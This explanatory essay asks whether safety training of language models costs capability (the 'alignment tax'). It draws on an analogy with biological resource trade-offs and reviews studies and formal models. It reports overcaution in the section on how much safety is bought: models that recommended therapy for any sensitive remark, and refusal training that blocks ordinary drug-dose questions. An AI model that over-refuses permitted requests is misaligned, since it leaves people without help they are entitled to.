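# Why safety training can appear free while hiding real capability costs

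## Safety training and the claim that it costs nothing

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages. Safety training is the part of the later stages that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, behave honestly or follow its developer's rules. Developers often report that this training leaves the model's abilities intact. They may be right, but a rising test score can hide a real loss. Evolutionary biologists have studied the same kind of problem since the 1980s. Two traits can compete for an animal's limited food, yet the best-fed animals may have more of both.

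### How developers train and test a model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers, often billions, that determine its output) until it predicts text well. The resulting model, called a raw or base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. When OpenAI researchers asked the raw model GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped.

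That example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper describes the next two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model to imitate them; InstructGPT used about 13,000 requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

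Refusal training applies the same tools to harmful requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), paid workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of two replies. Training then pushed the model towards the less harmful reply. Many developers now add a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This helps to produce models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls large reasoning models.

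A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In HumanEval, for example, the model writes short Python functions and is scored on whether they pass tests. Testers can present a question by itself ("zero-shot") or after a few solved examples ("few-shot"), and the choice can change the score a lot.

A capability cost is ability that a model loses, or never gains, because of safety training. A trade-off is a causal relation in which, at fixed resources, more of one trait means less of another. It differs from a negative correlation, which is only a pattern across cases. Safer models could be more capable on average even if safety training made each of them less capable than it would otherwise have been.

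### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of capability from safety training the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. Wiktionary traces the first phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the reading list in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Yudkowsky had written in 2017 about added development time, so the cost did not have to be a lower test score.

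Measurement began with Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who raised the concern in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that aligned models might perform worse than raw ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fairly credits them with the first study of the tax, though they did not coin the term.

Askell and colleagues tested a very mild intervention. They wrote fourteen fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before each test question. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. They also trained models to behave as if the conversations were there. On two Python benchmarks, the smaller models did significantly worse with the conversations, while models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better.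 On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models of every size did slightly worse, though the formatting of the questions changed scores far more than the conversations did. Askell and colleagues warned, in a caveat that deserves more attention, that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. Mixing pretraining data into the RLHF stage recovered most of the loss, but not all of it. The losses came from teaching the model to follow instructions. InstructGPT mostly did what users asked even when the result could be harmful, and the paper left training models to refuse for later work. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that training a model to refuse reduces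 its capabilities.

Bai and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities. For large models, their answer was "an almost-categorical no". They averaged accuracy over seven question-answering and language benchmarks. Models below about 10 billion parameters were less accurate after RLHF, severely so in some cases. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the trained models were more accurate than their raw versions zero-shot and matched them few-shot.

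Bai and colleagues note two possible distortions. They collected the human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better. Their multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

A bigger problem is that the comparison is between a raw model and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness training teaches a model to take a question as asked, which should by itself raise zero-shot scores. The gain vanished in few-shot tests, which fits that explanation. Harmlessness training could have removed some of the gain and still left a net improvement. In the same paper, workers judging helpfulness alone preferred models trained only for helpfulness to models trained for both. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to their data, which taught models how to avoid harmful requests but rarely how to handle them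 well. They still expected that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

These models are all several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, and none is a reasoning model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how safety properties change with model size and finds that most comparisons cover two to five sizes within a single family. It makes no claim about current frontier models. The 2022 result shows that the tax can shrink with size under one training recipe, but it doesn't establish a general law.

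Recent papers still report that safety training barely reduces capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to the usual training mix to make models better behaved, reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities". *SafeSteer* (2026) says that alignment often degrades general capabilities, then presents a method with "only minimal degradation" on five benchmarks. The size of the loss matters commercially. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can move to a less careful rival.

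### Three comparisons inside one question

"Is safety training free?" sounds like one question. It runs together at least three, and they can have different answers for the same model.

The release comparison sets a new model against the one it replaces, and it is the one that customers and readers of launch announcements see. The training-step comparison measures how the safety step changed a single model, with everything else held fixed. The budget comparison sets the model against what the same money, computing power and staff time would have produced if none of it had gone to safety.

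Suppose a developer has the following scores on some benchmark. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Last year's release | 70 |
| This year's model without the safety step | 82 |
| This year's model with the safety step, as released | 80 |
| What this year's whole budget would have bought with no safety work | 83 |

The release comparison shows a gain of 10 points, the training-step comparison a loss of 2, and the budget comparison a loss of 3. A developer can truthfully announce that the new model is safer and 10 points better, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that safety training did not reduce capability. Nothing in the announcement would correct that mistake.

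If the safety step instead raised the score from 82 to 82.5, the training-step comparison would show a gain, but the budget comparison would still show a loss of half a point. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, prompted a dispute that is roughly about this difference. The post argues that some alignment techniques make models more capable, and offers RLHF as the leading example. One commenter replied that if a lab knows a cheaper way to improve capability, money spent on alignment is still a tax. Another doubted that capabilities would suffer if raters rewarded only helpful answers and ignored harmlessness. The first reply is about the budget comparison and the second is about the training-step comparison, so evidence that settled one would not settle the other.

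Published definitions do not always use the same baseline either. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from just before safety training to just after, which is close to the training-step comparison. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the safety-trained model's score from the pretrained model's score, though there may be other training stages between the two. A stage that teaches the model to answer questions could lower the difference, and careless fine-tuning of any kind could raise it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

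A cleaner experiment would compare two models that differ only in the safety content of their training. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes RLHF models trained only on helpfulness data and others trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Comparing benchmark scores for such a pair, with the amount of training matched, would show the effect of harmlessness training on capability more clearly than any comparison with a raw model.

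The budget comparison is the hardest to make, because the alternative model usually doesn't exist, but researchers can roughly estimate the resources involved. Ouyang and colleagues report that the two main training runs of their largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a standard measure of computing), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for the total cost, including labelers, software and researchers' effort, is 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost.

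Spending on alignment instead of a larger model doesn't have to be a loss. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the raw GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment work was a better investment than a larger model. But this result is about following instructions, which customers will pay for, and it doesn't carry over to refusals.

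### How much safety for the price?

A loss of capability means little unless it is reported alongside the safety gained. Safety training that changes nothing reduces no capabilities. Training a system to refuse half of all harmful requests may not reduce them either, while training it to refuse nearly all of them may.

In two more invented cases, method A lowers a benchmark score by half a point and leaves a model that complies with 30% of harmful requests, while method B lowers the score by two points and brings compliance down to 2%. These results don't show which method would lower the score less at the same compliance rate. To find out, a researcher would have to apply method A more strongly until compliance also fell to 2%, then measure the score again. The total drop might be one point, or five.

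Canale includes this requirement by defining capability cost as the capability a model loses when it reaches a fixed safety target, which consists of a named evaluation and a tolerated rate of violations. The loss can be measured in benchmark points or in the equivalent amount of training compute. Leike proposes another unit, the extra compute needed at the time of use to recover the lost performance. If the safer model has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match the original, the extra compute is 100%. Measuring the loss in compute helps because two points on an easy benchmark and two points on a hard one can be very different losses.

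The early results measured the capability lost in exchange for modest amounts of safety. Askell and colleagues found almost no loss in large models, but their intervention included no examples of refusal. InstructGPT's remaining losses were also small, but the model would still usually comply with a harmful instruction.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. When they gave harmlessness ten times the weight in their preference models (their name for reward models), accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

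### Hidden costs and false ones

A masked trade-off is a real trade-off that appears neither as a negative correlation nor as a measured loss. Well-funded developers may spend more on both safety and capability, so the two rise together across models. Other training may offset a capability loss or repair it later. A benchmark may have too few questions to detect a small drop, or may test an ability that safety training didn't affect. Losses may also be hidden because developers choose which models to release and researchers choose which results to publish. Finally, a model may keep its benchmark scores but be less useful to people because it refuses their harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

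Researchers can also find a cost that isn't there. Fine-tuning on almost anything can make a model forget some of what it knew, so a drop after safety training need not come from the safety content. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the tax to a flaw in the training method, which uses text unlike what the model itself would write. Researchers can check for such effects with a control run, in which they train a copy of the model in the same way, on data of the same form, but without the safety content. Scoring can also mislead if a grader treats a refusal or an unfamiliar answer format as a lack of knowledge. The models being compared may differ in more than their safety training, and with enough benchmarks, a few scores will fall by chance. If developers release only models that are notably safe or capable, the two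 qualities can look opposed among released models even when neither affects the other.

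## How differences in resources can hide a trade-off

Eggs take energy to make, and a bird cannot spend that energy on keeping warm or fighting disease. A bird that lays many eggs should therefore be less likely to live to the next breeding season. Yet biologists who count eggs and follow the birds often find that those that lay more also survive better. In a short 1986 paper, *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources*, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how this could happen, and a lot of later work on hidden trade-offs starts from it.

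They compared the birds to households. A family on a fixed income that spends more on its house has less to spend on its car. Across a town, though, families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars as well, because some families earn more than others. This correlation doesn't mean that buying a bigger house helps to pay for a car. Birds may also differ in their resources. One that holds a better territory, or is better at finding food, can lay more eggs than other birds and still have a better chance of surviving the winter.

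*Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an ecological version of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Here each group would be all the birds with a given amount of food, and within each group, birds that lay more eggs tend to survive less well.

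### The Y model

Biologists call van Noordwijk and de Jong's account the Y model, because a single stream of resources forks in two. Acquisition, written A, is the total that an animal obtains. Allocation, written B, is the share of that total, between 0 and 1, that the animal gives to one of two traits. If R is what goes into reproduction and S is what goes into survival, then

R = BA and S = (1 − B)A.

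R and S always add up to A, so for an animal with a given A, every extra unit of R means one less unit of S. This trade-off doesn't depend on which other animals are in the population.

A field biologist can rarely observe A or B directly, so has to compare R and S across animals. The usual starting point is their covariance, which is the mean of the product RS minus the product of the two means. It is positive if animals with above-average R tend to have above-average S, and negative if they tend to have below-average S.

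Suppose that A and B vary independently, so that well-fed animals divide their food no differently from hungry ones. The mean of RS is then the mean of B(1 − B) times the mean of A². From here on, let A and B outside a variance stand for their means, and let var stand for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The mean of B(1 − B) is B(1 − B) − var(B), and the mean of A² is A² + var(A). The product of the two mean traits is A²B(1 − B). Multiplying out and subtracting leaves

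cov(R, S) = B(1 − B)var(A) − A²var(B) − var(A)var(B).

Differences in resources raise the covariance by B(1 − B)var(A), because an animal with more resources has more of both traits. Differences in how animals divide their resources lower it by A²var(B). The product var(A)var(B) also lowers it but is usually small.

Biologists often shorten this to the rule that the trade-off doesn't show when acquisition varies more than allocation. Taken literally, the rule is too loose because the raw variances of A and B aren't comparable: A might be in calories, while B is a fraction. Weighting the variances by B(1 − B) and A², respectively, makes them comparable, and leaving out the weights can easily give the wrong sign.

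### A worked example with language models

Now let R be a language model's capability and S its safety, both measured in units of the resources put into them. A is the compute, data and skill available to its developer. In this invented example, developers have 100 units on average and give 80% of them to capability, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in that share. The rows differ only in how unequal the developers' resources are.

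| Standard deviation of A | B(1 − B)var(A) | A²var(B) | var(A)var(B) | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 144 | 25 | 2.25 | +116.75 | +0.60 |
| 12.6 | 25.4 | 25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 25 | 0.06 | −21.06 | −0.64 |

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of R and S, so it ranges from −1 to +1. The more capable models are also safer when resources are very unequal, but less safe when resources are nearly equal.

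The trade-off is the same in all three rows. A developer with 100 units who moves five of them from capability to safety loses five units of capability, no matter how many units its competitors have.

One developer in the unequal population has a budget of 130 units and gives 75% of it to capability, which yields 97.5 units of capability and 32.5 of safety. Another has 70 units and gives 85% to capability, which yields 59.5 and 10.5. The richer developer gives a larger share to safety and still has a much more capable model. If it had divided its budget as the poorer one did, it would have reached 110.5 units of capability. Its larger safety share therefore reduced its capability by 13 units, but comparing the two finished models would not reveal this loss.

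One remedy is to compare only developers with equal resources. This would work if a researcher knew A exactly, because the correlation at any given A would be −1. In practice, the researcher might know how much compute each developer used but not the quality of its data or the skill of its staff. Suppose compute accounts for 80% of the variance in A in the unequal population. Among developers with the same average amount of compute, A would still have a standard deviation of about 13.4, just above the break-even value of 12.6, and the correlation would be about +0.05. A study that adjusted for compute would therefore find almost no relation between safety and capability, even though every developer gave up one unit of capability for each unit of safety.

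### Tests in animals

The equation follows algebraically from its assumptions, but the evidence is mixed on whether differences in acquisition hide trade-offs in living populations.

A scorpion mother with a given amount to invest can have many small young or fewer large ones. In *Offspring Size-Number Trade-Offs in Scorpions*, Brown (2003) used 30 datasets from 10 species, some covering several populations or years of one species. For each dataset, Brown calculated the correlation between the size and number of offspring, and compared it with the ratio of the variance in allocation to the variance in total investment. The trade-off was strong where mothers differed little in how much they invested but a lot in how they divided it, as the Y model predicts. The pattern also held within a single species, *Centruroides vittatus*, and remained after correcting for the mothers' body size. But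 Brown didn't change any scorpion's food supply, so the populations may have differed in other ways too.

Burying beetles allow a more direct test. Their larvae feed only on the carcass of a small animal, so an experimenter can control a mother's resources for breeding by choosing the size of the carcass. Richardson and Smiseth (2018), in *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages*, gave 187 females either plenty of food or little food at each of three stages of life. As larvae, some were removed from the carcass at about half the weight of the others, which made them smaller adults. As adults, some went without food for the week before breeding, while others had three meals. For breeding, each female got a mouse weighing either 3–8 grams or 23–28 grams. Crossing the three treatments gave eight groups.

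With all the females pooled, the number of larvae in a brood had no detectable relation to their average weight. Once Richardson and Smiseth took the treatments into account, larger broods had lighter larvae, but only on the small carcasses. The mother's own size and recent meals did not affect this relation.

The statistical support for the carcass effect is modest. Its p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if carcass size made no difference) was 0.027, and it was the only one of eighteen effects on three possible trade-offs to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. With that many tests, one such result could easily be luck. An earlier experiment on the same species adds some support, since it also found a weaker trade-off on larger carcasses. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality*, a later paper on these beetles, says there is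 good evidence for a trade-off between the size and number of offspring.

The beetles always finished the small carcasses, but 90 of the 106 broods on large ones left meat behind. Richardson and Smiseth say that variation in resources masked the trade-off, which is a fair description of the pooled data. But their own explanation implies that there was no trade-off to mask on the large carcasses, because food was no longer scarce. A masked trade-off and an absent one are easy to confuse because neither produces a negative correlation.

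They looked for two other trade-offs, between egg size and egg number and between brood weight and the mother's lifespan, but found neither, even after accounting for resources. Perhaps neither exists in this species. Reproduction may instead have weakened a trait that nobody measured, such as immunity, which matters less in a clean laboratory than in the wild. Or some beetles may use the same food more efficiently. In the water flea *Daphnia pulicaria*, traits that should compete still rise together after researchers control for food, because the animals differ in how well they use it.

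The most recent test went against the Y model. Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *How resource acquisition influences the detection of trade-offs*, raised male Australian field crickets on a continuous range of diets, then resampled them to build populations with different distributions of food intake. They found trade-offs, most clearly between immune function and traits that matter after mating, but the spread of resources had no systematic effect on how strong the trade-offs looked.

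This suggests that crickets don't fit the equation's assumptions well. The equation must still hold wherever two traits divide one pool and the split is independent of the pool's size. Winkler and colleagues suspect that animals divide their resources in several stages, and that this hides trade-offs more than unequal intake does.

### Uneven splits and many branches

The derivation assumed that rich and poor animals divide their resources in the same way on average. Sébastien Descamps and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2016. In *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection* (2021), Douhard, Douhard and colleagues agree that it is too restrictive for the range of strategies found across species.

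If the share a developer gives to capability depends on its resources, the correlation between capability and safety can become negative. Suppose three developers have 70, 100 and 130 units, and the richer ones give capability a larger share: 70%, 80% and 85%. Their capability is then 49, 80 and 110.5, and their safety is 21, 20 and 19.5. The correlation is negative even though resources are very unequal. Between the poorest and the richest developer, capability rises by 61.5 units while safety falls by 1.5, so a reader might conclude that gaining a little safety means giving up an enormous amount of capability. In fact, each developer can still trade one unit of capability for one unit of safety. If the richer developers had given safety a larger share instead, capability and safety would have risen together even more strongly than if shares were independent of resources.

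The Y model also has only two branches. When three traits draw on one pool of resources, two can rise together while the third falls. Houle (1991), in *Genetic Covariance of Fitness Correlates*, argued that more genes are likely to influence acquisition than the split between any particular pair of traits, because many traits affect how much food an animal gets. Inherited differences in acquisition could then outweigh inherited differences in allocation, and two competing traits could show a positive genetic correlation.

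Worley, Houle and Barrett (2003), in *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits*, studied what happens when animals or plants divide their resources in stages. A plant might first split its resources between growth and reproduction, then split the reproductive part between seeds and pollen. In their main simulations, every plant had the same total resources, but seeds and pollen could still rise together because some plants put more into reproduction than others. The earlier equation applies here, with the reproductive budget in place of A. When plants varied more in the early split than in the later one, natural selection could at first move traits in the opposite direction from that expected from the trade-off.

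Developers divide their budgets in stages, first between pretraining and post-training, then between helpfulness and safety within post-training. Suppose two developers have 100 units each. The first spends 10 on post-training, with 6 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. The second spends 20, with 13 for helpfulness and 7 for safety. The second developer's model is both more helpful and safer, even though the budgets are equal and the two goals compete for the same post-training money. The extra 10 units came out of pretraining, which a comparison of helpfulness with safety would not show.

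*The improbability of detecting trade-offs and some practical solutions* (Johnson and Nassrullah, 2024) reports simulations in which adding branches weakened the relation between any two traits, whether it was positive or negative. With two branches, the relation was negative when resources were distributed symmetrically and positive when most individuals had little and a few had a lot. The second distribution is probably closer to the situation of AI developers, a few of which have far more compute than the rest.

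### How far the analogy reaches

Some of the resources that go into a language model come from a shared pool. A chip running safety training can't run anything else at the same time, and an engineer working on it can't spend those hours on other work. The Y model is therefore a natural way to describe the budget comparison.

It also gives a reason to expect positive correlations. Judging by InstructGPT's costs, alignment may take only a small share of a developer's resources. Suppose developers give safety 5% of their resources on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Under the Y model, the correlation between safety and capability turns positive once the standard deviation of resources exceeds about 9% of the mean. Real developers' resources surely vary much more than that. A finding that safer models are more capable is therefore weak evidence that safety training doesn't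 reduce capability.

A positive correlation isn't evidence of a hidden trade-off either. The Y model has a trade-off built in, because R and S must add up to A, but a population in which safety didn't reduce capability at all could show the same correlation. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to hold resources fixed or intervene.

Acquisition is harder to measure in language models than in beetles. The general capability factor, the dimension along which most benchmark scores rise together, may partly reflect acquisition. But that factor is calculated from capability scores, so it would also include any capability loss caused by safety training.

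More seriously, safety and capability need not compete for a fixed pool of resources. Garland, Downs and Ives recognise six common causes of trade-offs in biology, and a limited shared resource is only one of them. Another is functional conflict, in which a feature that helps with one task hinders another. A limb with good leverage for force is worse for speed, however well the animal eats. Refusal training could work like this. It might take very little compute and still make a model too cautious to answer an ordinary question about drug doses. We could infer almost nothing about the size of that loss from the safety budget, and a bigger total budget might not repair it.

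According to Douhard and colleagues, breeders have made chickens grow almost five times as fast in less than half a century and have doubled the yearly output of laying hens. Health and fertility problems came with these gains, even though farms usually provide plenty of feed. When Douhard and colleagues surveyed studies of more and less productive breeds and lines, they found little support for the popular explanation that the animals divert energy from maintaining their bodies into meat, milk or eggs. Selection for more output per unit of feed did generally reduce the energy that animals used for maintenance, but without harming survival or later reproduction. Competition for energy therefore doesn't seem to explain the side effects. Likewise, showing that a developer has plenty of compute would not show that safety training is harmless.

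Training a model to understand what a person is asking for may help it both solve problems and follow rules about harm. Because the same work then improves both traits, R and S no longer have to sum to a fixed total. A capable model can also enlarge the pool of resources by bringing in revenue that buys compute for the next model.

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models less accurate but not large ones, much as the beetles' trade-off appeared on small carcasses but not on large ones. Large models may have spare capacity, as the large carcasses had spare meat. But the resemblance alone is weak support for this idea, and the distortions that Bai and colleagues noted could produce the same pattern.

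### Four ways to look for a trade-off

The easiest way to look for a trade-off is to compare individuals as they are. Biologists measure two traits across a population and calculate the correlation. The equivalent for language models is to compare safety scores with benchmark scores across released models. Unequal resources distort this method the most, and they can create the appearance of a trade-off as well as hide a real one. Knops and Koenig (2012), in *Sex Allocation in California Oaks*, found a negative correlation between male and female reproduction in three species of oak. They concluded that this correlation, which many biologists would have taken as a sign of a trade-off, was a by-product of differences in water and soil. Trees with more water and better soil grew more and invested more in female reproduction, which takes most of an oak's reproductive resources. The share that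 trees gave to reproduction as a whole stayed constant.

It is more informative to manipulate one trait and measure the other, as when a biologist adds eggs to some nests and removes them from others. The beetle experiment went only halfway, because Richardson and Smiseth set each mother's resources but let her determine the size of her brood. The link between number and weight within each group was therefore still a correlation. For a language model, the full version is to compare a safety-trained model with a control run that starts from the same saved copy. Both have the same earlier resources, so those resources can't explain a difference between them.

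Biologists also compare relatives, such as siblings, half-siblings, or parents and offspring, to estimate whether the genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other. The nearest counterpart is comparing models trained from the same base model. These models share their pretraining, which removes the largest difference in resources, but one team may still have had better data and more time for the later stages. As with Houle's genes for acquisition, this advantage could put the team's model ahead on both safety and capability and hide a trade-off between them.

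In a selection experiment, biologists breed from the individuals with the most of one trait over many generations and see whether another trait declines. A developer could similarly push safety further over many rounds of training while tracking capability. Worley and colleagues call artificial selection a "powerful, but not foolproof" way to find trade-offs. In their simulations, it exposed a hidden trade-off between seeds and pollen when plants varied about as much in how much they put into reproduction as in how they divided it between the two. If the total varies far more than the division, the plants with the most seeds are mostly those that put more into reproduction overall, and breeding from them can at first raise pollen as well. The same problem could affect a developer that keeps the safest of many candidate models. If the candidates differ in training data quality, the safest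 may also be the most capable, and capability can rise for several rounds before the trade-off appears.

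## Mathematical accounts of when safety must cost capability

The Y model assumes a trade-off, but language models may not have one between safety and capability, in which case safety training would have no capability cost to hide. Engineers often face trade-offs between safety and performance. For example, a controller that copes with the worst disturbances tends to perform worse on average. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives this example but describes such trade-offs as poorly understood in language models. Researchers have since tried to work out when safety must reduce capability and to design training that avoids the loss.

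### Safety and capability as directions

As a model reads text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called a representation. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers think models encode some concepts as directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction might make a model more likely to refuse, and moving it in another might make the model better at arithmetic.

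*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) builds a theory on this idea, in which training shifts the representation. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is how far it goes in the capability direction. The shift can't be longer than a budget, B, which comes from the penalty that developers usually add during RLHF to keep a model close to its starting point.

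Let α be the angle between the two directions. To find the largest safety gain for a given change in capability, split the shift into a part along the capability direction and a part at right angles to it. The first part has length ΔC and adds ΔC cos α to safety. By Pythagoras, the second part can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) long, and each unit of it adds at most sin α. Together they give Young's frontier:

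ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose the angle is 120° and B is 1, so the two directions partly oppose each other. Training that moves the model straight along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 units of capability. Training that holds capability fixed still gains 0.87 units of safety, so gaining the last 0.13 means losing 0.5 units of capability. Training that moves the model halfway between the two directions gains 0.5 units of each. A capability loss is unavoidable only if the developer needs more than 0.87 units of safety and can't let the model move further from its starting point.

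### What the tax rate leaves out

Young measures the link between safety and capability with a tax rate, τ. With one capability, τ is cos² α. With several, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the span of the capability directions. The safety available without changing any of those capabilities is B√(1 − τ).

The table applies the formula to five angles, with B equal to 1.

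| Angle | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Safety gain with capability fixed | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Because the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle, it is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, although safety training raises capability in one case and lowers it in the other.

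At 0°, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of safety gained adds a unit of capability. The hard case is therefore 180°. Young mistakenly places it near 0°, writing that there "any safety gain comes at nearly one-to-one capability cost". The error may come from using one direction to represent both safety and danger. Young defines the safety direction as measuring "safety-relevant content", which could include dangerous knowledge. If the direction measured danger, training would move against it, and any capability pointing the same way would fall. But ΔS would then be an increase in danger, and Young calls it a safety gain.

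The theory allows safety and capability to help each other, and Young derives a separate result for that case. The tax rate shows which capabilities are closely tied to safety, but not whether they will fall or rise. Developers therefore couldn't measure it before training to learn which capabilities will suffer, as Young suggests they could. Reporting cos α for each capability, with its sign, would fix this.

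Young reports no experiments. The theory also assumes that the directions stay fixed as the model changes, which is plausible only for small changes, and that the right safety direction is already known.

### Whether wider models lose less

The theory's most useful prediction is that capabilities unrelated to safety add less to the tax rate as the representation gets wider, meaning it has more dimensions. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so m′ capabilities unrelated to safety add about m′/d to the tax rate. Forty of them would add about 0.04 in a model with 1,024 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 4,096.

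Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves, and Young expects these to remain at any width. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a good understanding of what the reader believes, so a wider model wouldn't separate them. The incidental overlap also stops shrinking if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width.

Random overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so on this account safety training should improve some unrelated capabilities and worsen others, with no change on average. The size of each effect depends on the overlap itself, which is typically about 1/√d. Quadrupling the width d from 1,024 to 4,096 would cut the incidental tax rate to a quarter, but would only halve the typical effect on any one capability.

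Young proposes plotting the capability lost on each task against model width. A loss that falls towards zero as width grows would be incidental, while one that levels off above zero would come from the task. A fair test would require every model to reach the same safety target, as in Canale's definition of capability cost. Canale also tracks the data or compute each model needs to reach that target, since a large model might lose little capability but need more training, or the reverse.

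*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same kind of safety data, which allows a rough check of Young's prediction. Safety gains were similar on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to harmful requests: the 0.5-billion-parameter model improved by 48 points and the 7-billion-parameter model by 46. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the small model lost 5.4 points and the large one 7.0. But the small model started much lower, so it lost 24% of its score, while the large model lost 11%. Whether the loss shrank with model size therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF hurt only their smaller models fits Young's prediction better, but they weren't testing refusal training alone.

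### Conflicts in the training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, instead look for the conflict between safety and capability in the data. They also study the opposite order of training, in which a developer starts with an aligned model and fine-tunes it on a task such as coding while trying to keep it safe.

One way to do this is to mix in safety examples with a weight, λ. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of capability is at most λ times a sum over the inputs that appear in both datasets. A shared input adds more to the sum if it is common in the safety data and if the two datasets' answers to it differ greatly. A question about drug doses could appear in both, with an answer in the medical data and a refusal in the safety data. A request to sort a list of numbers would probably appear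 only in the coding data, so it would add nothing to the sum.

This result is an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't show that any loss must occur, even though the title refers to fundamental trade-offs. If the datasets share no inputs, the limit is zero. The proof also compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task answer on every task input and the safety answer everywhere else. This assumes that one model can do both, which Young's crowded representation puts in doubt.

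Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They used Orca, a set of general instructions and answers, in place of safety data, and measured "safety" by how well the model still predicted Orca's answers. Fine-tuning on code edits, which have little in common with Orca, caused the smallest capability loss. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, another general instruction set, caused a larger one. This fits the theory, but the experiment included no refusal training. They also tried keeping the model's parameters close to those of the aligned model, which is similar to choosing a small B in Young's theory. This preserved alignment well but limited how much the model could improve on the task.

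If the same logic holds for refusals, capability losses should occur mostly on questions that resemble harmful ones. Performance on arithmetic should barely drop, so an arithmetic benchmark would be a poor measure of the loss.

### Training that avoids capability directions

In the 120° example, training could achieve most of the safety gain without any capability loss, as long as it avoided changing the model along the capability direction. Three groups have built methods that aim to do this.

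The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* modifies the gradients used in safety training. A gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly improve some objective. The method computes general gradients on two small sets of examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then subtracts from each safety gradient the part that lies along these general gradients. To first order, the remaining change does not affect performance on those examples. The method recomputes the general gradients every few steps.

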